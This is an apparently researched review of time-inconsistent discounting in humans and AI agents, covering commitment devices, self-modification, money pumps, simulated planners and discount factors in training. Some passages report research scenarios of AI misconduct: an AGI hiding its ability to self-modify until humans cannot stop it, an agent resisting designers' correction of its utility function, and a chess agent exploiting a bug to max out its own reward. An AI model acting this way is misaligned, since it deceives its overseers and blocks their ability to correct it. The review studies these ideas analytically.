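The value of precommitment also depends on how well the agent can do without it. In the three-step game of Lattimore and Hutter, foresight alone gets the first self 8 of the 9 it would get with precommitment, so binding itself adds only 1. Since it gives the reward at step 1 a weight of 2, it would give up to half a point of reward at that step to bind itself. The person with one film ticket and β = 1/2 would give up much more, because commitment is worth 3.5 to them. Without it, they see the film worth 3 on the first Saturday, whereas with it they see the last film, which they value in advance at 6.5.

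An exponential agent would not give up anything to bind its future self, because it will keep to its plan anyway. A naive agent also refuses, because it wrongly expects to keep to its plan. Agents with the noisy foresight that Gabaix and Laibson describe also reverse their choices without wanting to bind themselves. An agent's refusal to give anything up for commitment is therefore poor evidence that its preferences are consistent.

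### Ways to bind a later self

The simplest method is to remove the tempting option, as the recovering alcoholic does. This works however impatient the later self is, but the agent can't get the option back if circumstances change. Suppose the larger reward, 1.5, might not arrive, and the agent will learn at step 10 whether it is coming. Removing the smaller reward at step 0 is then worthwhile only if the larger one is at least 73% likely to arrive.

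A penalty for taking the smaller reward of 1 leaves that choice available, so the agent can still take the 1 and accept the penalty if the larger reward fails to arrive. At step 10 the agent values the larger reward at 0.75, so an immediate penalty of slightly more than 0.25 is enough to make it wait. The agent discounts a delayed penalty, so the penalty must exceed 0.5 if it is due one step later and 2.75 if it is due ten steps later.

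The agent can also delegate the choice to another person or program, which must use the agent's present weights for each date. An exact copy of the agent would be useless, since it too would restart its clock at step 10 and take the reward of 1.

Finally, an agent that can edit its own program can change its discount schedule. The new schedule applies to every later choice, including those the agent did not foresee, whereas removing options or adding penalties requires it to anticipate each temptation.

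### Miller and Yampolskiy's argument

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) applies these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level. The paper uses the economists' definition of rationality, under which an agent has complete and transitive preferences and chooses what it most prefers. This definition does not restrict how preferences change over time, so a rational AGI could have an inconsistent schedule.

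They describe three ways an AGI might get its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. The function might emerge unpredictably from the code, come from human preferences, or be the programmers' deliberate choice. If it emerges unpredictably, they expect it will "almost certainly" be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This inference is weak because it relies on the number of possible functions, not on how likely each one is to arise. An AGI that inherits human preferences seems a more plausible case.

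In their example, an agent with κ = 1 will choose on Tuesday between a reward of 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

Miller and Yampolskiy expect an AGI with inconsistent preferences to treat its later selves as, in some sense, other agents. They build on Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems would usually protect their utility functions, because a successor with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. Omohundro allowed exceptions where a change would improve how others behave. For example, an AGI might give itself a visible dislike of yielding to blackmail so that nobody tries to blackmail it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) adds cooperation,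 bargaining, promises and threats as possible motives. An AGI with inconsistent preferences has a similar reason to change its utility function, because doing so would improve how its later selves behave.

The AGI might instead weaken its later self by reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information. The later self might then decide that following the earlier self's instructions was safer than trusting its own judgement. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that this fails when the earlier self cannot foresee the situations the later self will face, and that a less capable later self may make bad decisions.

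They also give reasons why an AGI might not rewrite itself, at least at first. Its programmers may have blocked such changes, it may dislike changing itself, or it may have easier ways to bind its later selves. It may also want to hide its ability to self-modify until humans can no longer stop it. In their most exotic case, an AGI puts off the rewrite because even a few nanoseconds spent on it would delay capturing resources that the expanding universe is carrying out of reach.

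But delay has a drawback that they do not discuss. The agent's preferences may change before it rewrites itself, and the rewrite would then preserve the new ones. In the choice between 1 and 1.5, rewriting at any step up to 8 secures the larger reward, while rewriting at step 10 commits the agent to the smaller one. An agent that foresees this has a reason to act early, even if that reveals its capabilities.

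Miller and Yampolskiy conclude that time inconsistency makes AGI harder to align with human values, since such a system is not even aligned with its own future self. They urge programmers who can choose the utility function to pick a time-consistent one. Their argument is informal, concerns ideal planners, and includes no experiments. Consistency would make an agent's plans easier to predict, but it would also make an agent with harmful goals more consistent in pursuing them.

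### Would the agent become an exponential discounter?

A hyperbolic agent that can edit itself need not switch to exponential discounting to make its preferences consistent, though people sometimes claim it would. The agent judges any rewrite by its current weights, so its best successor is one that maximizes those same weights, attached to the same dates. By the consistency theorem, any fixed list of dated weights keeps plans stable, so this successor is consistent.

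Abram Demski (2012) suggests in *A hypothesis concerning discounting* that a hyperbolic agent that could modify itself perfectly would fix its discount curve to one point in time, and its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life. Its weights would depend on the date instead of the delay. Rasmusen illustrates this distinction in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* with a person whose discount rate is 10% for the first year, 6% for the second and 5% for the third. If the rates belong to calendar years, the person still agrees with the original plan when the second year begins.

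Miller and Yampolskiy's proposed rewrite is also a frozen schedule. Their AGI gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. The sum t+m is the time from the rewrite to the reward, so it stays the same as the agent ages. The first step of delay after the rewrite halves a reward's weight, but 100 steps later an extra step reduces it by only about 1%. The agent that updates its beliefs about an unknown risk has the same schedule, although the rewritten agent need not learn anything.

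No exponential schedule would serve the first self as well in every environment. Suppose the agent will face two choices, and that it has κ = 1 at step 0:

| Choice | Weighted values at step 0 | What the agent wants | Exponential successor agrees if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at step 1 or 1.3 at step 2 | 0.500 and 0.433 | take the 1 | γ is below 0.77 |
| 1 at step 10 or 1.2 at step 11 | 0.091 and 0.100 | wait for the 1.2 | γ is above 0.83 |

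No single γ satisfies both conditions, but a successor with frozen weights makes both choices as the first self wants.

The result of freezing depends on the original schedule:

| Sliding schedule | Weight on date t, frozen at date 0 | The agent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 1/(1+t) | becomes more patient as it ages |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 at date 0, then βδ^t | is exponential with γ = δ from the next step |
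| Constant horizon of H steps | 1 before date H, then 0 | looks less and less far ahead, then has no preferences |
| Exponential | γ^t | is unchanged |

The common claim is therefore right for a quasi-hyperbolic agent, whose only inconsistency is the special weight on the present, but wrong for a hyperbolic one. Designers who chose a steep hyperbolic schedule to keep an agent short-sighted could end up with a far more patient agent than they intended if it freezes that schedule. For example, an agent with κ = 1 will wait at most 9 steps for a reward 10 times as large as an immediate one. If it freezes its schedule, then 1,000 steps later it will wait about 9,000 steps for the same improvement.

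An agent might still prefer an exponential schedule if it had no reliable clock, because exponential discounting doesn't require it to keep track of its age. With frozen hyperbolic weights, it would have to know how long ago the rewrite took place, and it would become impatient again if someone reset its clock. Miller and Yampolskiy raise a more remote case, in which a copy of the AGI travels to another star at high speed. Because of relativity, the copy would experience less elapsed time than the original and might disagree with it on returning.

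Financial markets can also make an agent discount money exponentially without rewriting itself. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate compares sums of money at that rate. In their example, if the rate were 1% per day, the agent could choose the 30 on Wednesday and borrow 29.70 against it on Tuesday, which is better than taking the 16, however impatient the agent is. But a reinforcement-learning agent usually cannot borrow against future rewards.

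Demski also considers removing the conflict by having the present self accept its future selves' preferences and learn to "live in the present". He conjectures that people might settle at many different discount rates this way. Miller and Yampolskiy rule out such acceptance for a rational agent, arguing that an agent that preferred its future preferences would already have them.

### When an agent leaves itself unmodified

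Everitt and colleagues study agents that can rewrite themselves. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Whether and how it changes itself depends on how it evaluates the future.

A hedonistic agent scores future events by the utility function it will have at that time. It does best by adopting a function that gives every situation the maximum score of 1, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it make this change by typing a command in place of a move, after which it has no reason to play well.

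An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all its future actions, whatever changes it makes to itself. This assumption resembles a naive agent's mistake. It makes the agent indifferent to self-modification, so the agent may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent judges future outcomes by its current utility function and correctly predicts how a modified self would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts does as well by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. The agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, so it rejects a policy that would act worse after any of them, because that policy has a lower expected return. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its computations.

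They warn that a realistic agent would also resist its designers' attempts to correct a faulty utility function. It might switch off any part of its design that requires it to explore or learn new values.

The theorem assumes exponential discounting, under which the agent's later selves rank the remaining plans as its first self did. Under a sliding hyperbolic schedule the rankings can change, so we need to distinguish a policy, which specifies an action for every history, from the program that produces it. If the agent computes its best policy at step 0 and follows it forever, it waits for the reward of 1.5. If it instead stores its utility function and schedule and replans at every step, it takes the reward of 1, even though its code has not changed. At step 0, the replanning agent values leaving its program alone at 0.091 and freezing the schedule at 0.125, so a realistic agent of this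 kind has a reason to modify itself.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) notes in a footnote that the theorem holds regardless of discounting, because the utilities can be rescaled. Rescaling works if each date has a fixed weight, since that weight can be included in the date's utility. Under a sliding schedule, a reward's weight also depends on when the agent evaluates it, so no single rescaling works for all the agent's selves.

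Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had earlier proved a related proposition and concluded that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its discounting. He defines agents with any sliding discount schedule whose weights have a finite sum, but for the proposition he replaces the schedule with a constant γ. He also assumes that the environment cannot read or change the agent's program, and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement.

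Hibbard argues by contradiction. If switching to another program gave a higher expected return, it would have to do so after at least one possible next observation. Each program's value at that point is an immediate utility, which is the same for both, plus γ times the value of what follows. Cancelling the shared terms shows that the other program would make a better choice at the next step. But the original program already makes the best choice there, so switching cannot give a higher expected return.

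This argument requires both selves to agree on which choice is best. Under a sliding hyperbolic schedule, the program's best choice at step 10 is the 1, but at step 0 it considers the 1.5 better. The contradiction therefore disappears, and Hibbard's rule allows the program to freeze its schedule because doing so is a strict improvement. The same objection applies to the constant-horizon reinforcement-learning agent he describes elsewhere in the paper. His proposition supports the narrower conclusion that an exponential agent will keep its γ.

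That conclusion matters when γ is lower than the designers wanted. Suppose an agent has γ = 0.99 but its designers would have preferred 0.999. It can choose either one point per step for 69 steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for 69 steps and one point per step from then on. The agent narrowly prefers the first stream. At the designers' γ, the first stream is worth about 67 points and the second 933. The agent has no reason to correct its γ, because the correction would lead it to choose the second stream, which is worth slightly less at its current γ. Tětek and colleagues prove that such losses can be large but do not grow as the agent keeps modifying itself.

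The losses can grow if the agent is bad at finding the best action. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose initial plan may fall short of the best possible return by a small amount ε. A loss at step t is discounted by γ^(t−1) when evaluated from the start, so the agent may adopt a later policy that loses up to ε/γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this limit reaches the maximum possible return of 100 after about 920 steps. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, and the limit reaches it in fewer than 70 steps. Typical agents may do much better than these worst cases, which show that an imperfect agent can make harmful rewrites even when its discounting is perfectly time-consistent.

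### Bargaining between selves

Successive selves can disagree without sabotaging one another, just as people with different tastes can. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, Monday's self gains 2 if Tuesday's self waits, while Tuesday's self loses only 1 by its own weights. They would both be better off if Monday's self set aside 1.5 for Tuesday's self to receive only if it waits.

Such a deal is not always possible. In the choice between 1 and 1.5, the self at step 10 needs more than 0.25 to make waiting worthwhile, but the self at step 0 would gain only 0.034, so it cannot afford the payment unless savings grow quickly. Someone also has to enforce the deal, or the later self will take both the money and the tempting option. The selves cannot renegotiate as two people could, because the earlier one no longer makes decisions when the later one acts.

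Repeated choices make cooperation easier. Suppose the same choice comes up every ten steps, with no last occasion, and each self waits only if all earlier selves have waited. A self that takes the 1 gains 0.25 immediately, but its successors then stop waiting. By its own discount weights, the loss over the next 200 choices exceeds 0.25, so it waits. This is an equilibrium, so the selves need no outside enforcement. If the agent knows which occasion will be the last, however, the self at that occasion takes the 1, which leaves the self before it no reason to wait, and so on back to the first. The selves must also expect one another to follow the rule, since always taking the 1 is an equilibrium as well.

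### The money pump

A traditional argument against inconsistent preferences is that they are irrational because a trader could use them to take an agent's money without giving anything in return. Suppose the agent owns a claim to the reward of 1 at step 10. At step 7, a trader offers to exchange it for a claim to 1.5 at step 11, for a fee of 0.04. The agent values the exchange at 0.05, so it accepts. At step 10, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for a fee of 0.24. The agent now values the 1 at 0.25 more than the later 1.5, so it accepts again. It now has its original claim back but has paid 0.28 in fees.

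This works on a naive agent, but a sophisticated agent foresees the second trade and refuses the first. It would still pay 0.04 for an irreversible exchange, because that payment buys commitment.

Foresight does not protect every agent from exploitation. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz studies people with cyclical preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They can use backward induction to avoid the standard money pump, but a sufficiently persistent exploiter can still exploit them with a modified one. Rabinowicz had argued that sophisticated choosers were safe until he discovered the modified pump in 1997. He still doubts that being open to exploitation proves irrationality. His example does not show that the same pump works against hyperbolic discounters, whose preferences at any one moment need not be cyclical.

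Theorists also disagree about whom the trader exploits. If each self is a separate agent, the trader has merely profited from two agents with different tastes, and neither made a mistake by its own standards. But exploiting cyclical preferences also takes time, so this defence might excuse preferences that most theorists consider irrational. The defence seems stronger for an agent that could not have predicted the change than for one that could have but did not.

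Competition can prevent the loss even when the agent is naive. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that only reduces what they own. Rival traders would offer the same exchanges for lower fees until the profit disappeared. The result holds whatever consumers believe about their future behaviour, but it requires preferences that are separable over time, meaning that total utility is a sum of amounts for each period. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives an alternative condition that also protects consumers whose tastes change.

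In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. A monopolist could still exploit vulnerable consumers, and an artificial agent that deals with only one trader would be similarly exposed.

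## Simulated agents in small, known worlds

The theorems concern agents that always find the best plan. A real program has to search for a plan with limited computing time, and the search can go wrong for reasons unrelated to discounting. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues ran such a program under three discount schedules in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017).

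### Four points now or a thousand later

At each step, the agent can take 4 points and return to the start, or move one place around a loop. Moving earns nothing until the sixth move in a row, which earns 1,000 points. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the 4 points earned 792, and an agent that always went for the 1,000 earned 33,000.

The agent knows the rules of this world from the start, so learning can't explain any change in its behaviour. It plans by Monte Carlo tree search, simulating thousands of possible sequences of moves before each move. The search concentrates on sequences that have scored well so far, with an exploration bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The agent then makes the first move of the best plan it has found and searches again, which makes it a naive agent. To detect inconsistency, Lamont and colleagues compared each move with the one the agent had planned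 a step earlier.

Lamont and colleagues tried exponential discounting with values of γ from 0.1 to 1.0. The agent always took the 4 when γ was 0.4 or less and always went for the 1,000 when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, which they attribute to errors in the search. The agent never departed from its previous plan.

Power discounting gives step t a weight of t^(−β), and the effective horizon grows with the agent's age. They report one setting, β = 1.01. For about the first 100 steps, the agent took the reward of 4 every time. It then began to collect the reward of 1,000 occasionally, going back to the smaller reward for a while after each success. These periods became shorter until it pursued the larger reward every time. Its total of 15,412 points can only have come from 15 rewards of 1,000 and 103 rewards of 4. Again, no move conflicted with the agent's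 previous plan.

With hyperbolic discounting, κ ranged from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 once more and then set off for the reward of 1,000. It never set off, so all 200 of its moves were inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter had shown the same endless postponement in theory for an agent with a constant horizon. At every other value of κ, the agent kept to its plans.

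### Checking the hyperbolic result

The full paper reports that the agent chose the 1,000 when κ was above 1.8 and the 4 when it was below. This must be reversed, because a larger κ makes an agent more impatient. In the shorter conference version, Lamont and colleagues report the opposite, with the agent far-sighted below 1.8 and short-sighted from 1.8 upwards.

The result does not fit the formula even with the direction corrected. If the present reward has delay 0, the sixth move has delay 5, so the 1,000 is worth 1,000/(1+5κ) to an agent that sets off now. If the agent takes one 4 first, its plan is worth 4 + 1,000/(1+6κ). The table compares these plans with taking the 4 at all ten steps in the planner's horizon. The first two columns of values omit the few points the agent could collect after the 1,000.

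| κ | Set off now | Take one 4, then set off | Take the 4 ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 166.7 | 146.9 | 11.7 |
| 1.8 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 8.9 |
| 3.0 | 62.5 | 56.6 | 7.2 |
| 10.0 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 5.1 |

Throughout the tested range, the agent should set off at once. Postponing becomes better only when κ exceeds about 8.0. If the 1,000 instead arrives six full steps after the 4 it replaces, the threshold is about 5.6. The payments in the experiment came every six steps, which fits the timing assumed for the 8.0 threshold.

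The formula also rules out the short-sighted plan the paper reports, in which the agent intends to take the 4 at every step. However large κ is, a hyperbolic agent would rather take one 4 and then set off for the 1,000, because the weights on distant steps are nearly equal and 1,000 is much more than six rewards of 4. The agent should therefore go for the 1,000 when κ is below the threshold and postpone forever when it is above. The experiment instead found postponement at a single value of κ, and steady short-sightedness on one side of it.

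A sophisticated agent, one that foresees its own behaviour, would not get stuck. At κ = 10, taking two 4s before setting off is worth 18.4, less than the 19.6 for setting off now. If only the next payment of 1,000 is considered, the agent would therefore delay by at most one step, and only if it expected to set off at the next step. Lamont and colleagues did not test such an agent.

### Errors in the search

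The other two schedules show a similar mismatch. With exponential discounting, going for the 1,000 means giving up six rewards of 4. At γ = 0.5, the 1,000 is worth 31.3 and the six smaller rewards 7.9, so an exact planner would choose the 1,000. By the formula, the switch comes at γ = 0.36, or at 0.44 if the 1,000 comes one step later. The reported switch between 0.4 and 0.6 is close but somewhat high.

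The power-discounting result is much further from what the formula predicts. At step 1, the 1,000 is worth 6^(−1.01) × 1,000, or about 164, while taking the 4 at all seven steps the planner can see is worth about 10, so an exact planner would go for the 1,000 from the first step. Lamont and colleagues say in a poster on the same work that the growing effective horizon directly caused the switch near step 100. The horizon does grow, but by the formula it was already long enough at the start.

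In each case, the program acted more short-sightedly than its discount schedule implies, probably because of how tree search works. The planner estimates the value of a move by averaging over simulated futures, and most of these miss the 1,000 until the search has concentrated on the right path. If the planner chose moves at random, only one simulation in 64 would go straight round the loop.

The exploration bonus may matter too. The planner divides each value by the number of steps it looks ahead times the range of possible rewards, which is 10 × 1,000 in the hyperbolic runs. At κ = 1.8, this shrinks the advantage of setting off now over postponing from 11.3 to about 0.0011. The bonus for a move tried in 1,000 of the 10,000 simulations is about 0.0010, so it could easily obscure the difference. Lamont and colleagues warn that reproducing the hyperbolic result with other versions of their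 software may require different search settings.

The power-discounting agent's balance between value and exploration changes with age, because the weight on the present reward falls from 1 at step 1 to less than 0.01 at step 100. Shrinking all the weights together would not affect an exact planner, but here it makes the exploration bonus about a hundred times larger relative to the rewards. Lamont and colleagues knew the bonus could outweigh such small values, so they lowered it and used 100,000 simulations instead of 10,000. With so little exploration, the young agent may have settled on the reward of 4 before it found the 1,000, while the older agent searched more widely. Rescaling the weights at every step, so that the present always has weight 1, would test this. If the agent then pursued the 1,000 from the start, the growing horizon could not have caused the change.

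The experiment confirms that a program with a sliding hyperbolic schedule can postpone forever, even in a world it knows perfectly. The plan it kept remaking at κ = 1.8 is the one the formula predicts above κ = 8. The lack of inconsistent moves under the exponential and power schedules also agrees with the theory, though the test compared only consecutive plans. But the experiment is better evidence about one planner's behaviour than about the schedules. It does not establish the value of κ at which postponement begins, or that a growing horizon made the power-discounting agent patient.

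### Reading preferences from a route

A person's discounting can also mislead someone who watches their choices. If someone smokes every day but wants to quit, a simple learning program will infer that they prefer to smoke. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that allows for such conflicts when it infers what people want.

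The simulated agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in when she gets close. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would give in on that route, so she takes a longer one that avoids the shop.

The difference between them comes down to one number in the program. Each walker values an action a in state s, at delay d from the present, as

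EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + κd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d+1)]

where U is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the walker expects to take there. To predict a′, the naive walker asks what she would choose at delay d+1, using her present weights. The sophisticated walker asks what she would choose at delay 0, which is how her later self will actually decide. Both usually choose the action with the highest value, but some randomness in the model lets them make mistakes.

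Suppose κ = 1, the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café is worth 18. The shop is three steps away, and the café is five steps away by the short route or six by the detour. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 18/6 = 3 and the doughnuts 10/4 = 2.5, so Alice sets out for the café. One step from the shop, the doughnuts are worth 5 and the café, now three steps away, is worth only 4.5, so she buys doughnuts. Beth compares the detour, worth 18/7 = 2.57, with the doughnuts at 2.5, and takes the detour.

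With these distances, the detour makes sense only if the café is worth between 17.5 and 20. If it were worth slightly less, Beth would go straight to the doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she could walk past the shop without giving in. An observer who knows that a walker took a detour because of temptation can therefore infer a lot about the walker's preferences.

Evans and colleagues' program infers from a route what the walker might be like. It tries many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates, amounts of randomness and types of walker (consistent, naive or sophisticated), and uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations make the observed route likely. From Alice's route, it finds that she either chooses very randomly or is naive and likes the café somewhat more than doughnuts. If a noodle shop along Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her route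 is that she was heading there without knowing it was closed.

In another test, a walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour on the way to the café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts, because it had to treat the detour as a random mistake. When the program assumed that very random behaviour was less likely, its probability for the café rose further.

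Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. Of 50 people shown the same three routes, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The reported margin of 7 percentage points includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that people saw any preference. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's route after seeing earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. The highest-rated explanation was that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

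When other people wrote their own explanations without this background, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than time inconsistency. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because a naive or sophisticated walker takes these routes only for a narrow range of preferences. This agreement shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but people's guesses may also be wrong. Evans and colleagues list a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

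### Nudging a hyperbolic discounter

An AI system that tries to help people reach their goals also needs a model of how they discount future rewards. For example, a health app might remind someone that physical therapy will let them return to a favourite sport. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, ask whether such a system needs a hyperbolic model or a well-chosen exponential one is enough.

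In their simulations, the person can reach a goal worth 1 or a nearer distraction worth less. At each step, the AI can nudge the person, which lowers κ for that step only. Missing a necessary nudge can leave the person at the distraction, which is worse than the annoyance of an unnecessary one. The researchers therefore looked for a discount factor with which the AI would never miss a necessary nudge and would give as few unnecessary ones as possible.

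They set γ = 1/(1+κ) and call this value γ_safe. A hyperbolic discounter applies this factor to the first step of delay, which is the most heavily discounted. The exponential model applies it to every step, so it can underestimate the person's patience but never overestimate it. Whenever the person prefers the distraction, the model therefore predicts that preference.

This caution leads to some unnecessary nudging. Suppose κ = 1, a distraction worth 0.3 is one step away and the goal is four steps away. The person values the distraction at 0.15 and the goal at 0.20, so they need no help. In the model with γ = 1/2, the goal is worth only 0.06, so the AI nudges them anyway. If the AI knows the distances, it can use a larger factor. The largest safe factor here is 0.74, and with it the model correctly predicts that the person will reach the goal.

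An older approximation uses γ = e^(−κ), which assumes the person faces a constant risk equal to the average risk in Sozou's derivation of hyperbolic discounting. This value is also safe, but it is always lower than γ_safe (0.37 instead of 0.5 at κ = 1), so it leads to more unnecessary nudges.

The guarantee assumes that moves have predictable results, that the person makes no random mistakes and that effort along the way carries no penalty. The AI must also assume that a nudge can make the person perfectly patient. Moore and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions in simulations of 1,000 random worlds with 8 to 20 states each. The AI was given the person's κ but had to learn how moves led from one state to another. It gained 1 point when the person reached the goal, lost 1 when they reached the distraction and lost 0.1 for each nudge.

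The exponential model with γ_safe earned more than the hyperbolic model, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted their values more accurately on average, but its errors caused more missed nudges. When the researchers gave the hyperbolic model the true map of the world, it did as well as an AI with complete information. It took far more computing time than the exponential model because it had to average over solutions for many discount factors.

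Part of the exponential model's advantage may come from the test setup. The exponential model assumed that nudges had the greatest possible effect, whereas the hyperbolic model used their true effect, so the models differed in more than their discount schedules. Every run also began in a state where a nudge was needed, which favours a model inclined to nudge. Nudging at every step still did badly because it wasted too many nudges. A discount factor 0.2 higher than γ_safe also earned less because it missed more of the necessary nudges.

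A fixed exponential factor was good enough when the AI had little data and a missed nudge was much worse than an unnecessary one. Its advantage over learning γ from experience was largest when the goal was close and shrank as the goal got further away. Moore and colleagues suggest starting with γ_safe and adjusting it as data accumulate. The older approximation did slightly better for people with a very small κ. Applying either factor to real people requires an estimate of κ, which researchers can get from questionnaires about choosing between money now and money later.

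These simulations test the shape of the discount curve more than time inconsistency. Moore and colleagues left preference reversal out of their formal model, and say it is unclear whether an AI with an exponential model could plan ways for people to precommit. In the lunch example, an exponential model with γ = 1/2 predicts from the start that both Alice and Beth will end up at the doughnut shop. This prediction is right for Alice, although it misses her change of mind, but wrong for Beth, who reaches the café without help.

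*Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2025) uses quasi-hyperbolic agents to model people whose plans and actions can diverge. It describes the agents' behaviour with explicit formulas, which designers can use to work out helpful interventions. Earlier formulas of this kind required δ = 1, so that only the special weight on the present affected behaviour. The new formulas extend beyond that case.

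## What the discount factor does in training

In the simulations by Moore and colleagues, an AI with little data did better with a simple exponential model of a person than with the accurate hyperbolic one. Engineers who train agents often make a similar compromise by setting γ below the value the task calls for, because the agent then learns a policy that scores higher on the original task.

One reason to discount rewards in training is to reduce noise in the return. Suppose each reward varies independently around its average with a variance of 1. The total over 1,000 steps then has a variance of 1,000, while the discounted return at γ = 0.99 has a variance of only about 50. An action that immediately earns one extra point raises both by the same amount, so the agent needs about 20 times as many trials to detect the improvement in the undiscounted total.

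When an agent plans with a learned model of its environment, errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the one before. A model that has a 95% chance of getting each step right gets 14 steps in a row right less than half the time. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that the best planning length in four simulated control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. Planning 20 steps ahead instead of the usual 6 reduced returns by 8.8% to 85.8% in three of the tasks. The planner makes a new plan from a real observation after every action, so it can control a system for much longer than it can predict it.

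### Fewer data, shorter horizons

In Tetris, a line cleared late counts as much as one cleared early, so the natural discount factor γ is 1. But in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer got their best results with γ between 0.84 and 0.88. Their program cleared a little over 20,000 lines per game on average, compared with about 4,000 at γ = 1.

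Training with a discount factor γ lower than the task's own increases the loss from solving a different problem, but reduces the loss from errors in the value estimates, which build up over the horizon. If the task's γ is 0.9 and each round of estimation is off by 1% of the largest possible value, one guarantee that combines the two losses is tightest when the agent trains with a γ of about 0.77.

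Petrik and Scherrer then show that such guarantees greatly exaggerate the errors when γ is close to 1, so they look for another explanation. A Tetris piece has 4 squares and the board is 10 squares wide, so the program clears at most one line every 2.5 moves on average. Rewards are therefore occasional, while estimation errors arise at every move, so lowering γ may reduce the errors more than it distorts the rewards. But in their example, this argument predicts an improvement only if the errors are at least 40% of the largest possible value, so the reason for the fivefold gain remains uncertain.

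Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found a more general reason. Suppose an agent estimates from data how likely each action is to lead to each state, then computes the best policy for that model. The policy may look good only because of accidents in the data, which is called overfitting. This is more likely when the agent has more policies to choose from.

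Jiang and colleagues proved that, for fixed rewards, fewer policies can be optimal when γ is lower. They count every policy that is optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent always takes the highest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is high enough.

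Their bound on the agent's loss also has two parts. The loss from planning with too low a γ shrinks to zero as γ approaches the task's own value. The loss from errors in the model grows at least as fast as the square of the effective horizon, and halving that loss takes four times as much data. The γ that minimizes the total bound is therefore lower when data are scarce.

This bound shows the direction of the effect but is too loose for choosing γ. For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.99, it rules out the worst possible loss with 95% confidence only after about 250,000 samples of every action in every state.

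Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with a true γ of 0.99 and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best γ for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, rising with the amount of data. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests policies on data held back from planning, came close to the best fixed value for each amount of data.

The same pattern appears when the model is exact but the search is approximate. On the RockSample benchmark, a tree search similar to the one Lamont and colleagues used did best at an intermediate depth. The best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

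### A lower discount factor as a penalty

Many agents estimate values by temporal-difference learning. After moving from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent adjusts its estimate V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is the discount factor. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that lowering γ in this update is equivalent to keeping it high and penalizing large value estimates.

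Let γₑ be the task's discount factor and γ the lower one used in training. Multiplying the error by γₑ/γ gives

(γₑ/γ)·[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] = (γₑ/γ)·r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)·V(s)

The right-hand side is the usual error for γₑ, except that the rewards are slightly larger and an extra term pulls V(s) towards zero. A penalty of λV(s)², with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ), produces this extra term. If the learning rate is also smaller by the factor γ/γₑ, both methods produce the same sequence of estimates. For γₑ = 0.99, λ is about 0.02 at γ = 0.95, 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5.

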